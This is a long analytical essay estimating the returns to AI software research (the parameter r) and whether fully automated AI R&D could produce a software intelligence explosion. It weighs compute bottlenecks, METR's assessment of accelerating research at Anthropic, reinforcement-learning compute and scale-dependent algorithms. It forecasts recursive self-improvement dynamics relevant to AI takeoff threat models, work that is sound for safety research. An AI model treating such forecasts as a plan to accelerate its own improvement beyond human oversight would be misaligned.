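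Ho also checks the guess against actual models. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so tenfold annual progress would make DeepSeek-V3's software about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. Ho finds this hard to explain by changes in algorithms alone, because the two designs are fairly similar. He thinks better training data account for much of the difference, but he isn't sure the numbers add up.

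Ho's article supports Eth and Davidson's objection that the usual threefold figure is too low. Ho writes that replacing it with tenfold should raise estimates of r several-fold. In Ho and Whitfill's calculation, however, the change only slightly more than doubles r, because the formula uses logarithms and ln 10 is about 2.1 times ln 3. Ho is unsure how fast software was improving before the recent growth of post-training, so the tenfold figure may describe only a short period.

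Scher's estimates on LessWrong are higher still. His weighted average of 60-fold a year would keep r above 1 even with fixed experiment compute. His overall guess, as Ho reports it, is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold. That corresponds to an r of 2.6, with a range of 0.6 to 4.6.

Ho's main objection to this kind of estimate is that each trend line passes through only a handful of models. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold gain were repeated every month for a year, the annual gain would be a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million.

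Distillation also affects measurements of catching up. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. An analyst who counts only the smaller model's compute would see training efficiency rise more than thirtyfold. But distillation reproduces an existing capability with less compute and doesn't by itself produce a model better than the best one available. A software intelligence explosion requires progress at the frontier, so fast catching up is weak evidence of a high r.

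### If compute for experiments stops growing

Ho and Whitfill's correction for fixed experiment compute comes from treating research input as

research input = K^s · L^(1−s)

where K is compute for experiments, L is labour, and s is compute's weight, about two thirds. Economists call this form Cobb-Douglas. If K stops growing, doubling L raises research input by 2^(1/3), or only 26%. The value to compare with 1 is then (1 − s) · r, which is a third of r.

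Tenfold annual growth in software then gives an estimate of 0.67, so progress would slow down after full automation. For the estimate to reach 1, software would have to improve about 32-fold a year. Anson Ho's range includes rates that high, but his best guess is far lower.

The size of this penalty depends on s, which nobody has measured well. Ho and Whitfill use two thirds, the middle of a guessed range of 59% to 75%. In a note for METR, Kwa (2026) cites an argument by Ryan Greenblatt for a value of roughly 45%. The table shows how much the choice of s matters when software improves tenfold a year.

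| Compute's weight (s) | r | r with fixed experiment compute | Yearly software gain needed to reach 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 2.2 | 1.2 | 7-fold |
| 50% | 2.1 | 1.1 | 9-fold |
| 59% | 2.1 | 0.85 | 15-fold |
| 67% | 2.0 | 0.67 | 32-fold |
| 75% | 1.9 | 0.48 | about 115-fold |

The second column hardly changes, while the required gain in the last column rises from 7-fold to about 115-fold. Even the two ends of Ho and Whitfill's range, 59% and 75%, lead to very different required gains.

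The case for a large penalty is that developers have to test ideas at scale. Anson Ho cites Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5 and has described many software ideas that work in small experiments but fail in large ones. More AI researchers could propose and code more ideas, but they would have to share the same chips to test them.

The penalty could also be larger than a factor of three. The Cobb-Douglas form assumes that enough extra labour can always make up for missing compute. If labour and compute are closer to strict complements, so that more of one is little use without more of the other, research input stops growing once compute does, and no value of r produces an explosion. If labour can easily replace compute, for example because better researchers learn more from each experiment, the penalty is smaller. Whitfill acknowledged in an online discussion that the Cobb-Douglas case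 is "just an example".

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily labour replaces compute. Their basic model implied that labour could readily replace compute, but a second model that allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments implied that it could not.

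Another argument against the penalty is that a better model contributes more to research than an equivalent number of extra copies. If each doubling of training efficiency is equivalent to two doublings of research labour, as Forethought estimates, the penalised values double. Tenfold growth a year then gives 1.3, and about 5.6-fold is enough to reach 1, so the Rosetta Stone estimate of 6-fold would be just above the threshold. This conversion applies only to training efficiency, so it doesn't raise the estimate from *The Price of Progress*.

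One might also argue that better software makes experiments cheaper, so that useful experiment compute keeps growing on fixed chips. Suppose useful experiment compute is K · A^φ, where A is software quality and φ (phi) measures how much cheaper experiments become. Full automation then produces acceleration if

(1 − s) + sφ > β/λ

But better software made past experiments cheaper too. Allowing for this in the balanced-growth calculation gives

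β/λ = sφ + 1/r

where r is still the ratio in the tables. The term sφ cancels, leaving (1 − s) · r > 1, the same condition as before. Cheaper experiments therefore help to pass the threshold only if software reduces their cost more in future than it did in the past.

The penalty also applies only if hardware stops growing. According to Kwa, compute is tripling every year. With compute weighted at 45%, that growth alone raises research input about 1.6-fold a year. Kwa calculates that if compute grew 8-fold in two years while AI made researchers 3.5 times as productive, research would go about five times as fast. AI progress could therefore speed up a great deal without a software intelligence explosion as defined here.

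Ho expects compute bottlenecks to be strong, though he is mainly concerned with compute for training runs rather than experiments. He leans towards thinking automated research would not dramatically accelerate progress, but he doesn't think the bottlenecks rule it out. He puts the chance of roughly five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year at about 15%. At his rate of tenfold a year, that much progress would take five years.

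### The research that AI already does

Ho and Whitfill measure labour by counting only OpenAI's employees, which is hard to defend for data from 2026. In a chart from OpenAI that Willison (2026) reproduces, the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. Over 250 working days, $600 a day is $150,000 a year per researcher, which a count of staff leaves out.

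METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most detailed evidence of how AI labour affects the pace of progress. A small team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on models, compute and staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

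The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks on one scale. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. The difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

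Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that the latest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. People who see only public models could mistake the change for a single jump followed by progress at the old speed.

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably contributed to its start in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. Outsiders can't check much of this reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers.

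METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica. This is only weak evidence against the penalty for fixed compute, because AI companies' compute is still growing.

### From faster progress to research input

Software progress has to speed up by more than a factor of two to double the pace of capabilities. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that capabilities depend on software quality multiplied by training compute. Suppose each used to grow by 1.1 log points a year, for a total of 2.2. If the total doubles to 4.4 while training compute grows at its old rate, software must grow by 3.3, three times as fast as before. Cotra estimates a software speedup of 2.5 to 3 times, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration is uncertain.

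Researchers must have sped up by more than software progress has. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, research output rises with the square root of labour, so making software progress 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the labour needed. Cotra therefore thinks the current gain in labour could be about tenfold, close to the roughly 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff report informally.

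Kwa reached a lower figure in July from a different kind of evidence. Anthropic had reported that its contributors were merging 8 times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helped only with the coding. In a Cobb-Douglas model, their total output then rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. The result barely changes under other assumptions about how well code can replace other research work.

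Kwa is more concerned that a line of code may no longer represent as much work as it did. In an earlier METR experiment, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If AI-written code at Anthropic is about 1.8 times as long as human-written code for the same purpose, the gain in research output falls to around 2. Researchers may also be writing programs of little value because AI makes it easy. Kwa settled on about 2.5 for coding agents alone, but others at METR disagree with the analysis. Cotra's estimate is higher partly because it covers all kinds of help from AI and applies to later models.

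The next table shows how these gains would change r if they arrived over a single year. It keeps OpenAI's growth rates for staff and compute because Anthropic's are not public in enough detail. The last two columns use Ho's tenfold guess and the software growth of 3.3 log points from the example above.

| Labour counted | Growth of labour (log points) | Growth of research input | r, software growing 2.3 | r, software growing 3.3 |
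|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff only | 0.85 | 1.15 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| Staff, made 2.8 times as productive by AI | 1.89 | 1.49 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| Staff, made 10 times as productive by AI | 3.15 | 1.91 | 1.2 | 1.7 |

In the last row, AI labour reduces r by about 40%. With fixed experiment compute, an r of 1.2 falls to 0.4 and an r of 1.7 falls to 0.58. The reduction could be larger, because Cotra's tenfold gain means each researcher works ten times as fast. A company would probably need far more than ten times the staff to match that.

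The compute data may already include some of this labour. If spending on compute includes the chips that run coding agents, the growth rate of 1.3 for compute reflects part of the agents' work, and adding all of that work to labour counts that part twice.

The acceleration is also a problem because dividing one growth rate by the other assumes that both are steady. If software growth tripled gradually over the year, some of the extra research raised the growth rate instead of offsetting the increasing difficulty of new ideas, so the simple ratio is too low. With λ = 1, staff who become ten times as productive, and software growth rising from 1.1 to 3.3, the full equation gives an r of about 2.5, while the simple ratio gives 1.7.

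The same equation gives an r of nearly 40 if research input includes only human staff. Staff numbers grew far too slowly to explain such an acceleration, so almost all of it appears in the equation as extremely high returns. Any estimate for 2026 therefore needs to include AI labour, but how much this changes r depends on how quickly the gain arrived.

The estimate is also sensitive to how fast compute grows. If research compute triples each year, as in Kwa's figure, it grows by 1.1 log points a year instead of the 1.3 that Ho and Whitfill measured at OpenAI. With staff growth unchanged, research input grows by 1.02 log points, and the r for tenfold software progress rises from 2.0 to about 2.3.

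### Spending on data and training environments

Ho and Whitfill also leave out what companies spend on data. Reasoning training needs many checkable tasks and simulated settings in which a model attempts them, called reinforcement learning environments. Anson Ho writes in his Epoch AI article that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data-related costs, including these environments. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had more than $1 billion in revenue. If better data cause much of the measured progress, research input should include the work of producing that data.

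Adding data spending lowers r only if that spending grows faster than the other inputs. Suppose OpenAI spent $500 million on data in 2024, on top of $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries. If each input is weighted by its share of spending and software growth is tenfold, r would stay at about 2.1 if data spending tripled each year and fall to about 1.7 if it grew tenfold a year. No company has published how fast its data spending has grown, but the growth has probably been fast, because reinforcement learning environments were a small expense before reasoning training.

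Data spending also changes the penalty for fixed experiment compute, because it reduces compute's share of the total, from 59% to 45% in the tenfold example. If AI systems can build the environments themselves, data work grows along with the rest of AI labour, and the penalised value is about 0.91, compared with 0.85 when data are left out. If the work depends on human experts whose numbers can't keep up, the value falls to about 0.53.

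## How much of the gain came from more compute?

Much of the improvement in reasoning models since late 2024 came from more compute rather than better methods. Developers sharply increased the compute they used for reinforcement learning, and the resulting models also use more compute per answer. Neither increase could continue for long on fixed hardware, so estimates of r should exclude the gains they produced. Nobody outside the companies can cleanly separate these gains from those due to better methods, but a rough correction could reduce an estimate of r based on recent models by half or more.

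### Compute for reinforcement learning

The step from GPT-4o to o1 needed little extra training compute. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Ho and Berg attribute the gain to a major algorithmic innovation. But OpenAI released o3 four months after o1 and, according to Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?*, almost certainly used ten times as much compute for its reasoning training. At that pace, compute for reinforcement learning would grow 1,000-fold a year, while total training compute at the frontier grows about fourfold.

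Few companies disclose how much compute they use for reinforcement learning. The table gives three estimates from Epoch AI and one from Ord. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord read his estimate off a chart that xAI showed when it launched Grok 4 in July 2025.

| Model | Developer | Reinforcement learning compute (arithmetic operations) | Share of pretraining compute |
|---|---|---|---|
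| Phi-4-reasoning | Microsoft | under 10^20 | under 0.01% |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | Nvidia | about 10^23 | under 1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | about 6 × 10^23 | about 20% |
| Grok 4 | xAI | not published | roughly 100% |

Microsoft and Nvidia needed little compute because they first fine-tuned their models on reasoning written by other companies' models, so their figures are a poor guide to the frontier. Ord estimated in November 2025 that companies had increased reinforcement learning compute about a millionfold from its starting point, while at most doubling the total cost of training. Kourabi and Patel write in *RL Environments and RL for Science* (2026) that this growth was still producing major gains in capability in January 2026.

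Total training compute can fall while compute for reinforcement learning rises. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* suggests that the company scaled up post-training on a smaller model instead.

Suppose a company trains a model with 100 units of compute for pretraining and 1 unit for reinforcement learning. A year later it trains another with 100 units for each, and the new model scores as well as the old one would have with ten times the pretraining compute. An analyst who knows only the pretraining compute sees no increase and credits software with the whole tenfold gain, or 2.3 log points. If research input grows by 1.15 log points a year, as in Ho and Whitfill's calculation for OpenAI, the analyst's estimate of r is 2.0. The Rosetta Stone estimates could contain this error, which would make r too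 high.

Counting all training compute lowers r to 1.4, because the total rose from 101 to 200 units, which leaves a fivefold gain attributed to software. That may still overstate software's contribution, because the company used 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning. How much of the gain came from better methods depends on how well the old methods would have done with the same 100 units of reinforcement learning compute.

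### What the extra compute buys

Ord compares the effects of two kinds of compute using charts OpenAI published when it announced o1. The charts plot scores on the AIME mathematics exam, one against compute for reinforcement learning and the other against compute for answering each question. A 100-fold increase in compute for answering raised scores from roughly 20% to 80%, while the same increase in compute for reinforcement learning raised them only from about 33% to 66%. Scores rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, so Ord calculates that going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning alone would take about 10,000 times the compute. A later OpenAI chart covering o1 and o3 fits this slope.

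By this rule, ten times as much reinforcement learning raises scores about as much as using three times as many tokens per answer. Ord finds that o1 needed about three times as many tokens as o3 to reach the same score. The extra compute would therefore explain the whole improvement at a given number of tokens, with little of it due to better methods.

Ord also cites two earlier studies suggesting that a 100-fold increase in pretraining compute has about the same effect as a 1,000-fold increase in compute for answering. Together, the two rules imply that a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute is equivalent to about a 2.2-fold increase in pretraining compute. In the example above, 100 times as much reinforcement learning compute would account for a factor of 4.6. Better methods would then account for a factor of only 2.2, so r would be 0.67 instead of 2.0.

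If the pace from o1 to o3 had lasted a full year, the extra compute would have been equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. That equals Anson Ho's best guess for a year of software progress. If reinforcement learning compute grew only fourfold a year, that growth would be equivalent to increasing pretraining compute by a factor of about 1.6.

The lowest figure in the example somewhat understates software's contribution, because a company with fixed hardware could still move compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning, and discovering that this is worthwhile counts as software progress. But the company can't keep increasing reinforcement learning's share of compute once that share is large.

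### Longer thinking and its cost

Ord attributes most of the gain in the first reasoning models to longer answers. He compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its likely predecessor at equal numbers of tokens and found that reinforcement learning had raised scores noticeably but not by much. Letting the newer model write about 30 times as many tokens raised them more. Ord therefore credits training with a smaller share of the gain than Ho and Berg do, who split it equally between training and longer thinking. But reinforcement learning also taught the model to use the extra tokens well.

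Training compute and the compute used to generate answers also cost developers very different amounts. In Ord's illustration, the tenfold increase in reinforcement learning from o1 to o3 raised total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining compute. Getting the same improvement from longer answers would have tripled the cost of each use of the model. The increase in reinforcement learning added little to the total because it started from such a small amount. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase makes the whole training run 5.5 times as expensive. Ord attributes the poor returns partly to the fact that a model gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute from reinforcement learning as from predicting text.

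Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a response to Ord, agrees that longer thinking is often a more efficient use of compute than more reinforcement learning, at least on tasks a model can already solve with enough tokens. But it argues that the extra cost of longer answers doesn't last. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve about 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or roughly fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimates that such costs generally fall very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year.

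The fall in cost is a good reason to expect developers to recover some of the cost of longer thinking. It is weaker evidence for a high r, because part of it comes from cheaper hardware. Another part comes from distillation, and Epoch AI cautions that distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than in other uses.

Epoch AI also doubts the 10,000-fold figure. Ord read it off a few points on charts that originally had no numbers on the compute axis, though he found a later version with the relative scale marked, and the o3 chart gave him a second check. The more serious objection is that the slope depends on the training method. Epoch AI cites experiments in which scores rose more than twice as steeply with one reinforcement learning method as with another, though at much smaller scales than o1 or o3. It thinks methods have probably improved considerably since then, largely through better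 and more varied training tasks. If so, the calculation above understates how much software contributed to later models.

### Improvements that depend on scale

A method that makes scores rise more steeply with compute is a scale-dependent improvement. It can make estimates of r too high even if an analyst counts all the compute correctly. The best evidence on such improvements comes from pretraining.

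In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues replaced one component at a time in a small modern transformer (3.6 million parameters) with an older version. They retrained the model each time and measured how much more compute it needed to predict text equally well. Most components made little difference. For example, a newer way of representing word order made training 1.44 times as efficient, and changes to the learning-rate schedule (how quickly training adjusts the model at each stage) improved efficiency by less than 5%.

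The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate effects of four changes gave a predicted gain of 3.43, but reversing all four at once made a difference of only 1.33.

They then trained transformers and LSTMs, the older type of network, at several sizes. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM varied with size, but the gains from later changes to the transformer were about the same at every size. To estimate total progress, they extended these curves to the size of historical training runs and added published estimates for some changes they hadn't tested.

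In total, efficiency rose 6,930-fold between 2012 and 2023, or 2.23-fold a year. Scale-dependent changes, mainly the transformer and a better way of dividing compute between model size and training data, account for a factor of 2,700. Dividing 6,930 by 2,700 leaves a factor of only 2.6, or about 9% a year. If research input grew as it did at OpenAI, r would be 0.70 with the scale-dependent changes and 0.07 without them.

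Removing these changes completely goes too far, because a developer with fixed hardware would still benefit from the transformer, just less than one whose hardware was growing. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives a fairer comparison using the same study's results for 2017 to 2025. Efficiency rose 21,400-fold with training compute growing as it actually did, but would have risen 155-fold if compute had stayed at 10^18 operations. The doubling time is about 7 months with growing compute and 13 with fixed compute, so holding compute fixed would roughly halve r. Most of the 155-fold gain comes from the switch to the transformer.

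All these figures depend on a long extrapolation. The researchers trained their LSTMs with fewer than 10^17 operations and extended the results to 10^23. Anson Ho of Epoch AI points out that scale dependence might differ at larger scales. The researchers acknowledge that more careful tuning might have helped the LSTMs, which would shrink the transformer's advantage.

Other evidence suggests that the study understates how much gains depend on scale. The study assumes a constant twofold gain from mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. Forethought cites two later estimates, one of 7-fold at 10^22 operations and the other of 20-fold at 10^20. The estimates differ in size, but the gain grows with compute in both.

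The study doesn't cover post-training. Reasoning models appeared after the period it examines, and the researchers tested neither fine-tuning nor reinforcement learning.

The choice of baseline also has a large effect on the measured gain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* describes a series of mixture-of-experts models trained with the same methods but increasing compute. Their efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but stays constant at twice that of ordinary transformers.

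### Comparing successive models

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) accepts that scale dependence makes estimates of r too high. He argues that the error is small if companies compare each new model with a recent one instead of a much older one, and he illustrates this with invented numbers.

Suppose a company trains its best 2025 model with 10^25 operations and its best 2026 model with 3 × 10^25. To match the 2026 model using its 2025 methods, it would need 10^26 operations. The usual calculation divides 10^26 by 3 × 10^25 and gives a gain of about 3.3.

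But in a software intelligence explosion, the company wouldn't have the additional compute. Davidson therefore proposes testing the 2026 methods with 2025 compute. The company trains a smaller model with the new methods and 10^25 operations, then works out how much compute the old methods would need to match it. In his example they would need 2.5 × 10^25 operations, so the gain is a factor of 2.5. This correction reduces the gain from 1.20 to 0.92 log points, which lowers r by about a quarter. An estimate of 2.0 would fall to about 1.5, and an estimate of 1.2 would fall below 1.

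More frequent comparisons reduce the error. Suppose compute and methods both improve steadily through the year and the company makes four quarterly comparisons instead of one a year. Each comparison covers a quarter of the new methods and a quarter of the growth in compute, so its error is a sixteenth of the annual error. The four errors add up to a quarter of the annual error, and r is only about 7% too high.

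Davidson is guessing about how companies measure progress. He suspects that rumours of tenfold annual gains come from the usual calculation, and he asks companies to publish how new methods perform at old levels of compute. His argument also casts doubt on most published estimates of r, which use data from a decade or more in which training compute grew by orders of magnitude.

### Does the reply cover reasoning training?

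The reply works only if compute grows little between one model and the next. Reinforcement learning compute grew tenfold in the four months between o1 and o3, so even a comparison of successive models can give a badly wrong estimate.

Suppose the company in Davidson's example increases its compute for reinforcement learning tenfold instead of threefold, and the benefit of new methods grows with compute at the same rate as before. The new methods are still worth a factor of 2.5 at the old level of compute, but the usual calculation now gives 4.6. Correcting it lowers r by 40%.

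Nobody has measured how strongly the gains from reasoning training depend on scale. Forethought thinks they probably depend on it to some degree, because reinforcement learning can strengthen successful reasoning only if the model sometimes succeeds. Several studies have also found that small models stop improving at a much lower level than large ones. But an experiment to measure the effect of scale would be hard to design, since reinforcement learning comes after many other choices about data and training. Reinforcement learning may also help most on unfamiliar kinds of problems, and researchers have no agreed way to measure that.

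A fair test would change only the method, holding the base model and the compute for reinforcement learning fixed. Companies could roughly approximate this test with their training records, which show how scores rise during reinforcement learning. But a model partway through a long run may score worse than one trained with the same compute in a run planned to be short.

One piece of evidence suggests that scale matters less for recent progress. Anson Ho of Epoch AI notes that capabilities improved over the year before he wrote though training compute grew little, and he thinks better data are a more likely explanation than scale-dependent methods. But better data might be worth more at larger scales, and a large increase in reinforcement learning may not show up in figures for total training compute.

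Davidson's reply would apply to reasoning training if reinforcement learning compute grew only as fast as total training compute, which grows fourfold a year. At that rate, reinforcement learning compute would rise by a factor of about 1.6 between models released four months apart, whereas it rose by a factor of ten between o1 and o3.

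## Does a young method of training push the estimate upward?

A young training method can make r look too high, because researchers find its easiest improvements first and can make each of them only once. In a simple model with a true r of 1, the usual estimate, a ratio of growth rates, starts at 2.6 and takes about two years to come down. But leaving out the newest method would make the estimate too low. Reasoning models have also kept improving quickly for longer than several forecasters expected, though this doesn't prove that r is high, since companies have greatly increased their research resources too.

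### Fast growth from a small stock of ideas

Little earlier work had been done on reasoning training when OpenAI released o1 in 2024, and the same was once true of pretraining. Tadepalli gives two examples of easy pretraining gains that developers have already used up: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of data.

The usual equation shows how a late start affects the estimate. If λ and β are both 1, then r is 1 and the equation becomes dA/dt = E, so each unit of research adds the same amount to software quality. The growth rate is E/A, or current research divided by the stock of past results.

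Let research input grow by 1.15 log points a year, as in Ho and Whitfill's calculation for OpenAI. Under balanced growth, software also grows by 1.15, and the stock equals about ten months of research at the current rate. A young method has a smaller stock. If it equals only four months of research, software grows by 3 log points a year at first. The growth rate g then follows

dg/dt = g · (1.15 − g)

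and falls towards 1.15. The table shows what an analyst would find by dividing the current growth rate of software by that of research input. The last two columns change one assumption each.

| Years since the start | Software growth (log points per year), r = 1 | Measured ratio, r = 1 | Measured ratio, r = 1 but λ = β = 0.5 | Measured ratio, r = 0.7 (λ = 0.7, β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
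| 1 | 1.43 | 1.24 | 1.53 | 1.04 |
| 2 | 1.23 | 1.07 | 1.24 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 1.02 | 1.12 | 0.75 |

The starting ratio is the same in every case, so the true r cannot be inferred from it. How long the error lasts depends on β. With a β of 0.5, close to the value for the chess program Stockfish, the ratio takes twice as long to fall. In the last column, the analyst would still find a value above 1 after a year, even though progress would slow under full automation.

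In practice, analysts measure growth over a period instead of at a single moment. With a true r of 1 and a β of 1, they would estimate r at 1.6 from the first year of data and at 1.4 from the first two years together.

The error comes from the balanced-growth shortcut, which uses the growth of current research, whereas the definition of r refers to cumulative research. The two grow at the same rate in a mature field, but in this example current research rises 3.2-fold in the first year while cumulative research on the new method rises 6.6-fold. Software quality also rises 6.6-fold, so using cumulative research on the method would give an r of exactly 1. Companies don't publish the figures needed to calculate it this way.

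### A single step counted as growth

The first reasoning models gained about tenfold over their predecessors, by the estimate of Ho and Berg of Epoch AI. Some of that gain was a single step that researchers can't repeat. Its effect on r depends on the number of years, T, over which an analyst spreads it. A tenfold gain is 2.3 log points, and adding it to the old growth rate of 1.1 gives

r = (1.1 + 2.3/T) / 1.15

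If T is one year, r is about 3.0. It falls to 1.6 if T is three years and to 1.1 if T is thirteen, roughly the time from 2012, when the pretraining data starts, to 2025. Without the step, r is 0.96. These figures all use a constant 1.15 for the growth of research input, although nobody has shown that it was that high for the whole thirteen years.

The right value of T is the typical interval between discoveries of this size, which we can't estimate from a single discovery. Anson Ho's guess that software improves tenfold a year is equivalent to the old rate plus a tenfold step about every two years. The formula also assumes that pretraining keeps improving at 1.1 log points a year. That rate includes the effect of the transformer, a rare and very large step, so it may be too high for a period without a comparable advance in pretraining.

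The Epoch Capabilities Index gives some idea of how much the first step matters. According to Epoch AI's data, the best score in June 2024 was 130.0, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In September, o1-mini raised it to 136.6, and by December the full o1 had reached 142.7. An analyst who used only those six months would find growth of about 26 points a year.

The rate is much lower over a longer period. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Alexander Barry*, a page that lists one researcher's findings. The best score rose by about 16 points a year from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-6 Astra. Starting with o1-mini leaves out the first jump and gives a little under 15 points a year. Including the jump therefore raises the rate measured over these two years by only about a tenth.

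The jump could matter more for individual companies, or for estimates based on one pair of models. Stockfish's sudden jump in 2020 shows that the shortcut can greatly overstate r in such cases.

### Effort and tests gather where the method works

Companies have concentrated reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, and most benchmarks test the same subjects. In its study of whether progress has accelerated, Epoch AI cautions that all three measures with a clear acceleration focus on these areas, which developers explicitly targeted. Progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

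METR's time horizon has the same limitation. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that models perform substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when it is scored automatically. METR has found similar exponential trends in other subjects, but at very different levels.

METR added harder and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. The update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, covers work related to AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new tests of AI systems in one task, and that METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results concern how well models perform, though, and models that perform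 poorly can still be improving quickly.

An invented example shows how such a gap would affect r. Suppose software improves by 2.3 log points a year on checkable tasks and by 1.1 on tasks that need judgement. If four fifths of benchmark questions are checkable, an average over them gives an r of 1.8. If only half of AI research is checkable, an average over research tasks gives 1.5. If the tasks that need judgement limit progress on all the others, the relevant r is closer to 0.96.

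The size of this bias depends on what AI research is like. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues that AI research suits current models better than mathematics does. Mathematicians want new concepts and understanding as well as proofs, whereas AI companies mainly want to know whether a change makes training cheaper or models better, which they can often test by experiment. On this view, models could make great progress in AI research without being able to choose profound research questions, just as they have already solved famous problems in mathematics.

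This is a good reason to expect checkable tasks to make up a large share of AI research. It is less convincing for decisions about which expensive experiments to run, because a company may not learn for months whether it chose well.

Selection can also lead analysts to undercount research input. They are interested in reasoning training because it succeeded. If they counted only the people who worked on it, they would leave out everyone who tried methods that failed. Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI avoid this error because they cover all of the company's staff and research compute.

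### Why the newest method belongs in the estimate

All these biases affected earlier methods too. The transformer was new in 2017, and the data on pretraining include the rapid gains that followed. An analyst who keeps those gains but excludes reasoning training because it is new applies a stricter test to the newest discovery than to earlier ones.

The size of this error can be estimated. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found a 6,930-fold gain from 2012 to 2023, most of it due to the transformer and other scale-dependent changes. With research input growing by 1.15 log points a year, that gain gives an r of 0.70. If only the small improvements had continued until 2025, at their old pace of 9% a year, r for 2012 to 2025 would be 0.60 without reasoning training. Including a tenfold gain from reasoning training raises it to 0.76, close to the value for the earlier period, so continuing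 the old trend took about one more large discovery. The comparison is rough because the earlier gains concern text prediction, while the tenfold gain concerns science and mathematics questions.

Long-run growth may consist largely of such discoveries. *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* (2025) fits a separate S-shaped curve to each wave of AI development, and each new curve begins before the previous one has finished leveling off. The combined curve fits the data best around the transitions between waves.

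Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, analyse a mathematical version of this idea. They assume that the contributions of different methods multiply, and that each follows an S-curve with a midpoint at a different date. They prove that the product grows exponentially before the first midpoint, then more slowly as each method matures, and levels off after the last. Between the first and last midpoints, the growth rate is roughly proportional to the number of methods that have yet to mature. Progress can therefore look smooth for a long time even though every method eventually levels off, but it continues only if researchers keep finding new ones.

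A growing research effort could keep producing new methods. Suppose each one multiplies software quality by ten, which is 3.3 doublings. These methods add about 0.3 to r if research input has to double twelve times before the next one appears, and 1.1 if it has to double only three times. At OpenAI's growth rate, research input doubles about 1.7 times a year, so twelve doublings take about seven years, the time between the transformer and o1. Faster growth in research would bring new methods sooner, but it would not change r if each method still required the same number of doublings.

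The interval might become shorter if AI systems are good at finding ideas that people have overlooked. Patel recounts an argument by the AI researcher Sholto Douglas that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier. Many had already identified attention, its central mechanism, as a promising way to process long texts. A large workforce of persistent AI researchers with knowledge of many neighbouring fields might find similar combinations quickly. This is a plausible reason for r to rise after automation, but one example can't show how many such ideas remain.

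Another reason not to discard the early gains is that their pace affects later progress if AI systems take over research while a method is still young. In the example with a true r of 1, software would keep growing at the rate it had reached when full automation began, multiplied by any sudden increase in the research workforce. Starting from 3 log points a year instead of 1.15 would make progress 2.6 times as fast, with no later slowdown.

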